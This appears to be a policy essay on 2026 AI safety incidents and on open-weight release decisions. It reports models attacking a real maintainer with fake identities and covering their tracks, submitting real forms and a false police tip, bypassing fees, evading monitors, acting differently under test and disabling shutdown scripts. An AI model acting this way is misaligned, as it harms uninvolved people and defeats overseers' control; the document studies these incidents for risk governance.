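In the most serious case, Mythos 5 was supposed to find a protected piece of data in the simulated network. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI discovered the incident on 28 July, three days after the agents' unsanctioned activity began. Its general security monitoring had picked up traffic through Tor, an anonymity network, and AISI ended every run within an hour.

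AISI had set up some of the tasks incorrectly, so they appeared to have no legitimate solution. But an agent also went out of bounds in some runs where it had the instructions it needed, so these errors can't fully explain the behavior.

Mythos 5's reasoning referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If this had been an honest mistake, better information should have corrected it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers edited this summary to indicate that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue.

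Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed replay, even after 16 such edits. With an added section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Yet as the edits accumulated, the model more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Its arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants.

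Five of the other six models in the experiment also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the exception, Opus 5.5, held back partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test. Anthropic's results make the problem look more specific to Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic ran replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. Either way, asking a model whether an action is wrong is a poor test of whether it will take it.

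False justifications can also mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic concluded one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident for this reason. But in the AISI case, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

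### Forms, fees and a false murder tip

Most unintended actions are much less dramatic. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude models did things they should not have on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Anthropic considers the effects minimal.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives several examples. After a university's online analysis tool returned an error, Mythos Preview found a flaw in the server and used it to run the calculations itself. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after it lost access to the practice copy. While a researcher at Anthropic was using Mythos 5 for ordinary work, the model used an access token, which a state agency's public dashboard gives to every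 visitor, to get data that the agency charges for.

The case that attracted the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. While practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, it sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description, though the page contained no such description. The model's instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but did not cover submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it.

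Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the White House said AI companies must now notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. Until then, affected parties had depended on the companies to notice incidents and tell them.

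### Tests with the safeguards off

The two most serious incidents happened in tests with safeguards switched off, and they did limited damage. Someone could reasonably object that they reveal little about how models behave in normal use. AISI says its test conditions do not reflect how companies offer these models to the public, and it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. OpenAI's experiments with Codex also suggest that ordinary customers face far less risk than the Hugging Face attack would imply.

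But testing a model is also using it, and Hugging Face's servers were real. Companies have to test dangerous abilities without filters, and they test their newest models this way, sometimes with thousands of agents at once. Some customers also get fewer safeguards. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to selected partners without the safety filters built into Fable 5, the public version. The incident in which a researcher's assistant got around a state agency's fee did not happen during a test.

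The limited damage is only partly reassuring. AISI says that several attempts nearly succeeded, and that an alert person stopped them, not a technical barrier. At Hugging Face, the agents had the passwords and access to do much more harm, but they were trying to cheat on a test. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the same agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

### Low risk because of limited ability

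METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of their safeguards or alignment training.

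METR also called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If METR is right, misalignment did not make Anthropic's July models fit the third claim, because their expected harm in internal use was probably tolerable. But this reason won't last, because AI companies spend most of their money removing the limits that METR relied on. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly have started small rogue operations, meaning copies running without permission, but could not have kept them going against a serious effort to shut them down.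 OpenAI's agents took over an internal system in June, and again in July after staff had rebuilt it. OpenAI's models have since become much better at hacking, as Astra's results on Zero Energy showed.

The expected harm from internal use is roughly the number of agent runs, multiplied by the chance that an agent seriously oversteps its limits during a run and by the average harm when one does. Better alignment training lowers that chance, but more capable models raise the average harm, and companies are running many more agents. If training halves the chance of an incident but a company runs ten times as many agents, it should expect five times as many incidents, and each may be worse.

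More capable models may also be harder to assess. If Opus 5.5 behaved well partly because it recognised the test, its good result is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. A company would then need to either show that its alignment training and monitoring work or slow down. METR did not think Anthropic had shown this. In November Dario Amodei announced that, to improve security and alignment, Anthropic would delay training its next model. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

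### Misaligned models with public weights

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it shut down the research model's known uses and locked away the weights by 23 July. Staff then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model this way after release, even if someone discovers a year later that it behaves badly on long tasks.

Releasing weights also allows many organisations to run the model. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per year of a serious accident with it. If 1,000 organisations run it independently, the chance that at least one has an accident in a given year is about 63%. Some will be more careful than OpenAI, but many will be less careful and have no security team to notice unusual traffic. Some may also weaken the model's restraints by fine-tuning it, intentionally or not.

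In tests in October 2026, a DeepSeek model disabled software that was supposed to shut it down. This doesn't show that open-weight models resist shutdown more than closed ones, but a shutdown mechanism that the model can disable is a more serious weakness in a downloaded copy, because only the person running that copy can stop it. When a model runs on its developer's servers, staff have other ways to cut it off.

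Many researchers nevertheless consider loss of control mainly a problem for the leading companies. Their models are months ahead, so dangerous behaviour should appear there first and give everyone else some warning. These companies also have far more computing power. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents running for days on OpenAI's machines, while most people who download a large model can run only a few copies. If a weaker open model escaped control, defenders could use stronger models to help contain it.

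This argument depends on companies noticing problems and reporting them. OpenAI published a detailed account, but Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. Companies also have no agreed standard for what evidence should stop a release, and a warning from one doesn't oblige another to keep its weights closed. The Indian Express lists Moonshot, which publishes some of the most capable open-weight models, among the companies that have disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents.

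Open weights have one clear advantage here, because outsiders can look for misalignment without asking permission. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and could not query the model that led the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues needed an agreement with Anthropic before a few researchers could read the full records. With an open-weight model, anyone could repeat their replays hundreds of times and inspect the model's internals at the point where it either attacks or does not.

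Outside study helps most before a model's weights are released, when the developer can still act on what people find. After release, it can improve the next model and warn careful operators, but it can't fix the copies that careless operators are running. For a model that acts mostly as a chatbot, or one too weak to do much damage, the benefits of outside study may well outweigh the loss of monitoring and recall. For a model that can break into a company's network unaided, that loss seems much more important, and the developer could get many of the same benefits by giving outside researchers deep access before release.

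Tse and colleagues saw no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control worse. The incidents of 2026 don't contradict this, since the models in the best-documented cases were all closed. But OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI found these cases by searching their own logs, and nobody searches the logs of the thousands of private copies of open models.

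## Choosing a deployment type for a particular model

A developer with a finished model has to decide who may use it, usually on incomplete evidence. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will make this decision. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports DeepSeek's view that the question is through which channel and under what conditions to release a model, and rarely whether to release it. DeepSeek still intends to publish weights, but it now requires separate approvals for its two channels, its own online service and public weights.

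### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek tests its models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation such as large-scale deception, and loss of control. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026), the testers ask what the model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and finally whether the safeguards in the deployment channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

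They also compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models that anyone can reach through an API. The result puts the model at one of three levels in each risk area:

| Level | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, safeguards, and approval by its ethics committee; it also considers a staged release |
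| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek will not accept. The company grades each area separately because a model that trails the leaders overall could still be the most dangerous one available in an area such as hacking. If the remaining risk is too high, the company can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

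DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its online service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the safety organisation Concordia AI gave a DeepSeek model the chance to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model tried to do so 40% of the time without filters and 12% with them, so a developer that tested only its online service would have underestimated this behaviour by a factor of three. Testing without filters is a minimum, since an attacker with the weights can also train the model not to refuse requests, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss.

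The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as security, legal, product and operations, and it may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek also separates the people who evaluate a model from those who manage its release. But the committee consists of DeepSeek staff, and the company does not promise to publish its safety-margin analyses, so outsiders will have to trust its judgement on the models that worry them most.

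Licence and usage terms look like a weak safeguard for open-weight models. DeepSeek lists them among its protections, but it publishes most of its open-weight models under the MIT licence, which doesn't limit what people use a model for. Stricter terms might not help much either, since researchers linked to the Chinese military reportedly used Meta's Llama even though its licence prohibited military use.

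The policy deals mainly with the claim that some models are too dangerous to publish. DeepSeek mentions research and less dependence on any single system as benefits of open weights, but it sets no threshold at which keeping a model closed becomes unacceptable. Its approvals cover only the online service and public weights, so a model that was denied both approvals could still be running inside the company.

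### How relative thresholds drift

DeepSeek's levels are relative thresholds, because they depend on what other companies have released. They are practical because a developer can rarely say how many attacks its model will cause, but it can run the same tests on its own model and a competitor's. Developers who use relative thresholds also avoid withholding abilities that anyone can already get by downloading another model. METR (2025) applies the same reasoning in a sample safety framework for developers, which requires special protection for unreleased weights but exempts models inferior to an open-weight model that is already available.

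The difficulty is that the models used for comparison keep improving. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 completed 11 of the 32 steps in the government institutes' simulated attack on a company network. If DeepSeek had graded models on that test alone, a DeepSeek model that completed 15 steps would have been at L2. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which completed 17. The same model would then have dropped to L1, and DeepSeek could have published it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

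The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves. A model as good at hacking as GPT-5.5 would probably have been at L3 in April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. By December it would have been at L2, because OpenAI had released the much stronger Astra. DeepSeek would then no longer have needed to document a safety margin.

A policy that limits only the harm each release adds can still let total harm exceed what society can tolerate. Suppose it allows any release that adds no more than 2 units of expected harm to what open models already cause, and society can tolerate at most 20 more units. Ten releases could reach that limit, and an eleventh could exceed it even if every developer followed the rule. Total harm could rise faster if several companies release models in the same month, since each would compare its model with the old baseline.

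One careless company can also weaken the standard for other developers. If it published a model beyond DeepSeek's red lines, DeepSeek would grade any slightly weaker model as L1. That is somewhat reasonable, because withholding the weaker model would not remove the stronger one from anyone's computer. But it means that a limit on total risk is most useful for preventing the first release that would exceed it. After that release, only defences can bring the risk back down.

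DeepSeek has partly allowed for this problem. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek records the severity, likelihood and uncertainty of each harm, along with the release's marginal and cumulative contribution to it. It also says it won't release a model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable, whatever the level. However, it relies on expert judgement and has published no numerical limit for the cumulative contribution.

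Keeping one baseline fixed would be a simple improvement. A developer could compare every new model with both the best open-weight model of January 2026 and the latest open-weight model, and publish both results. People could then see the cumulative change since January 2026, even if each step looked small.

The results of relative tests also depend on how carefully the developer runs them. Zhang notes that such comparisons need shared baselines, which are often hard to establish. A company that tries harder to bring out dangerous abilities in a competitor's model than in its own will get a reassuringly low level.

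### Absolute thresholds and tiers

An absolute threshold is a level of ability or danger that stays the same however many similar models other companies publish. One example is the ability to give a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon. Many large developers now have policies based on such thresholds. A developer might restrict a model to verified users if it crosses a lower threshold, and might rule out public release if it crosses a higher one.

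It can be very hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that it might soon be "difficult or impossible" to rule out that a model had crossed its next threshold. A developer in this position can treat the threshold as crossed, which may mean withholding a harmless model. Or it can go ahead on its own judgement, which makes the threshold much less fixed than it looks.

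Companies also set different thresholds. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Anthropic flagged a potentially high risk of Claude Opus 4 helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. General scores don't show that R1 was equally dangerous in biology. But there was no common standard for settling whether it was, and Anthropic's caution did not limit what DeepSeek published.

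Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a model becomes more open only as its developer demonstrates more safety. Most models would remain freely downloadable. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, the developer could give the weights only to credentialed researchers, much as the UK Biobank does with health data. Other researchers could use a sandbox, where they can experiment with the model without receiving its weights. Some models might never be safe enough for any open tier.

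The proposal contains no numerical thresholds. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop them with specialists in subjects such as chemical weapons. Intelligence and biosecurity agencies could contribute secret information, which the institutes would turn into guidance without revealing it.

The biggest practical difference between *Beyond the Binary* and DeepSeek's policy is the burden of proof. DeepSeek publishes an L1 model after a standard assessment and asks for more evidence as models improve. Under *Beyond the Binary*, a developer would have to show from the start that publishing was safe enough. That standard is hard to meet if, as Anthropic found, tests can't always rule out a danger.

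Vetted downloads are the riskiest part of the tiered system. Meta tried something similar with its first LLaMA model, and the weights leaked. A developer should therefore offer vetted downloads only if it could accept a leak, which means the harm expected from open release must already be close to tolerable. For a model like Astra, a sandbox would be much safer and could still allow a good deal of research.

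### What a staged release can reveal

Some evidence about a model appears only once people use it. In a staged release, a developer gives more people access in steps, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and decides at each one whether to continue. Selected partners may discover abilities that the developer's tests missed, and they get time to fix the flaws the model finds in their software. Once the model is available as a general service, the developer can see what ordinary users and criminals try to do with it and which jailbreaks work.

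A larger deployment stage is especially useful for revealing rare behaviour. Suppose a model takes a seriously harmful action once in every million tasks. The chance of seeing this at least once in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which is about 1% for 10,000 test runs and about 95% for 3 million tasks on a public service. A developer that sees no such action in 3 million tasks can be reasonably confident that the true rate is no higher than about one in a million.

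The calculation assumes that later tasks will resemble earlier ones and that someone will notice when the model misbehaves. OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble before the Hugging Face attack but restarted the tests.

Hosting a model on the developer's servers, even for a long time, can't show everything that will happen after its weights are published. Users of the service can't switch off its filters, and a serious attacker may wait for the weights. Before publishing them, the developer should therefore give independent testers a copy of the model that they can alter on secure machines. Letting customers fine-tune the model would provide more evidence, but only about the changes the service allows.

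It also helps to decide in advance which test results would stop a release. For example, a developer might commit to keeping the weights closed if testers with an altered copy of the model could break into a hardened network. Without such a rule, a company that has already announced a release date will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

### A worked example

This example applies the three claims to an imaginary model that is good at both hacking and research. All the numbers are invented. Each cell gives an expected harm, and the most harm that society will tolerate (T in the earlier notation) is 20.

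| Source of harm | Internal use | Selected partners | General service | Public weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1 | 2 | 6 | 30 |
| Misalignment | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Concentrated power | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Lost research | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 17 | 40 |

The risks of misuse and misalignment rise as more people run the model, while the risks of concentrated power and lost research fall. The misalignment risk never drops below its level under purely internal deployment, because a company that sells a model still uses it internally.

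Publishing this model would cause twice as much expected harm as society will tolerate, but every closed option is acceptable, so the model fits the first claim. Giving it to selected partners has the lowest total. Most developers would probably choose a general service instead, which is reasonable because its total is only one point higher and the table leaves out the everyday benefits of letting more people use the model.

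Now suppose that the developer tests altered copies and finds that filtering the training data worked unusually well. Attackers can't easily restore the missing abilities, so the misuse figure for public weights falls from 30 to 8. Alternatively, suppose that everything in the original table holds except that misalignment is twice as harmful as the developer thought. The totals become:

| Assumption | Internal use | Selected partners | General service | Public weights |
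|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 18 | 16 | 17 | 40 |
| Altered copies are much weaker | 18 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Misalignment is twice as harmful | 22 | 21 | 23 | 49 |

If altered copies of the model are much weaker, all four deployment options are tolerable, and the developer can choose among them on other grounds. If misalignment is twice as harmful, none of them is tolerable, and the third claim applies to the model.

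For the second claim, suppose instead that altered copies are weak and concentrated power is three times as harmful as in the original table. The closed options then total 36, 28 and 23, while public weights total exactly 20, so publishing would be the only tolerable choice. Two people could agree on every test result and still reach opposite decisions because one worries much more about a company having exclusive control.

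Single numbers also hide uncertainty. The misuse figure of 8 could average a 90% chance of 2 and a 10% chance of 62. If six months of staged release would probably show which is right, the developer has a good reason to wait, because it can still publish the weights later but can't withdraw them once they are out. Waiting also means lost research and higher prices, so it makes most sense when the developer expects to learn something specific.

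Real estimates would be far rougher than these, and a company that wants to sell or publish a model has an incentive to produce low ones. Such a table is mainly useful for showing which assumption the decision depends on. Here, the developer should put most of its effort into testing altered copies and measuring misalignment, since refining its estimate of lost research would change very little.

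### When every deployment type is too risky

If even internal use is too dangerous, the developer has to change the model, change how its staff run it, or not train it. When misalignment is twice as harmful, the closed options in the example total only slightly more than 20, so closer monitoring or cutting off internet access might make one of them tolerable. A model with a total of 60 under every option would probably need retraining or deletion.

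The safest time to choose a deployment type is before training, when there are no weights to steal and the company has not yet spent money on training. But nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Developers can estimate its capabilities from smaller models and pause training at intervals to test it.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that Anthropic had planned to start in November and will now start in January. Anthropic will use the time to improve security and alignment.

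Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. This rule restricts internal use, which most release policies don't cover, and allows much more time for checks than the 24-hour review that missed the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview.

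The delay may achieve very little by itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue during the delay. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix specific weaknesses.

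Amodei has also argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, since otherwise Chinese developers would overtake them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, objects that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. People in Washington told Qian that the US needed stricter export controls before it could slow down, but none had a clear answer when asked how large the lead should be. Chinese models have consistently tested months behind American ones, yet people keep describing China as about to catch up. Without an agreed figure, people will always have a reason to postpone slowing down.

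OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards. On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

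The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is the *N*th root of 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N). A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model might score 5. The measure is attractive because a developer can calculate it with little compute and track it throughout pretraining, long before the model has any users.

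Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting perplexity would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting text.

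Perplexity also doesn't show which abilities a model has or who will be able to use it. A limit based on perplexity could stop a company from training a strong mathematics model that it meant to keep on its own servers, while allowing a weaker model that was very good at hacking and that anyone could download. DeepSeek's separate grades for each risk area and channel would be more useful for that decision, although DeepSeek can assign them only after it has a model to test.

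Both companies set their own rules, and 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. An agreement between companies would reduce the commercial pressure, but only if most leading developers joined and someone could check their compliance.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models whether or not they publish the weights. It exempts open-source models from some of the paperwork, but not if they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act lets the European Commission enforce them from August 2026.

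A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Developers can't easily monitor a model once people have downloaded it, so the code encourages them to focus on clear documentation, safeguards before release, and warnings to the people who will build on the model. Özcan and colleagues worry that regulators could still examine closed models strictly while letting equally capable open ones through.

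The Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This could work well for a model on the developer's own servers, but recalling public weights would not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Most of what European regulators can usefully do about open-weight models must therefore happen before release. The Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that only its developer uses.

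California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and provide the state's emergency office with summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The law makes no exception for open weights, but it mostly requires disclosure and gives the state no power to block a release.

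SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. California's threshold may already be too high. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that. The European threshold is more likely to cover them. Any fixed compute threshold will gradually become a worse guide to danger as developers learn to train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

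China's rules have so far mainly covered public online services inside the country. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that in September 2026 the country's standards committee officially warned for the first time that the most powerful models could get around safeguards and resist shutdown. DeepSeek's policy followed less than three months later, but the law does not require it.

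Government bodies in Britain and the US have recognised that restricting the release of frontier weights is one of the strongest safeguards, but Zhang finds no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it. So for now the developer usually makes the final decision, and those who download a model have to do some of the checking themselves. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish the full analysis behind its decision, so an organisation covered by the EU's rules may need to commission its own safety tests before it uses DeepSeek's weights for high-risk work.
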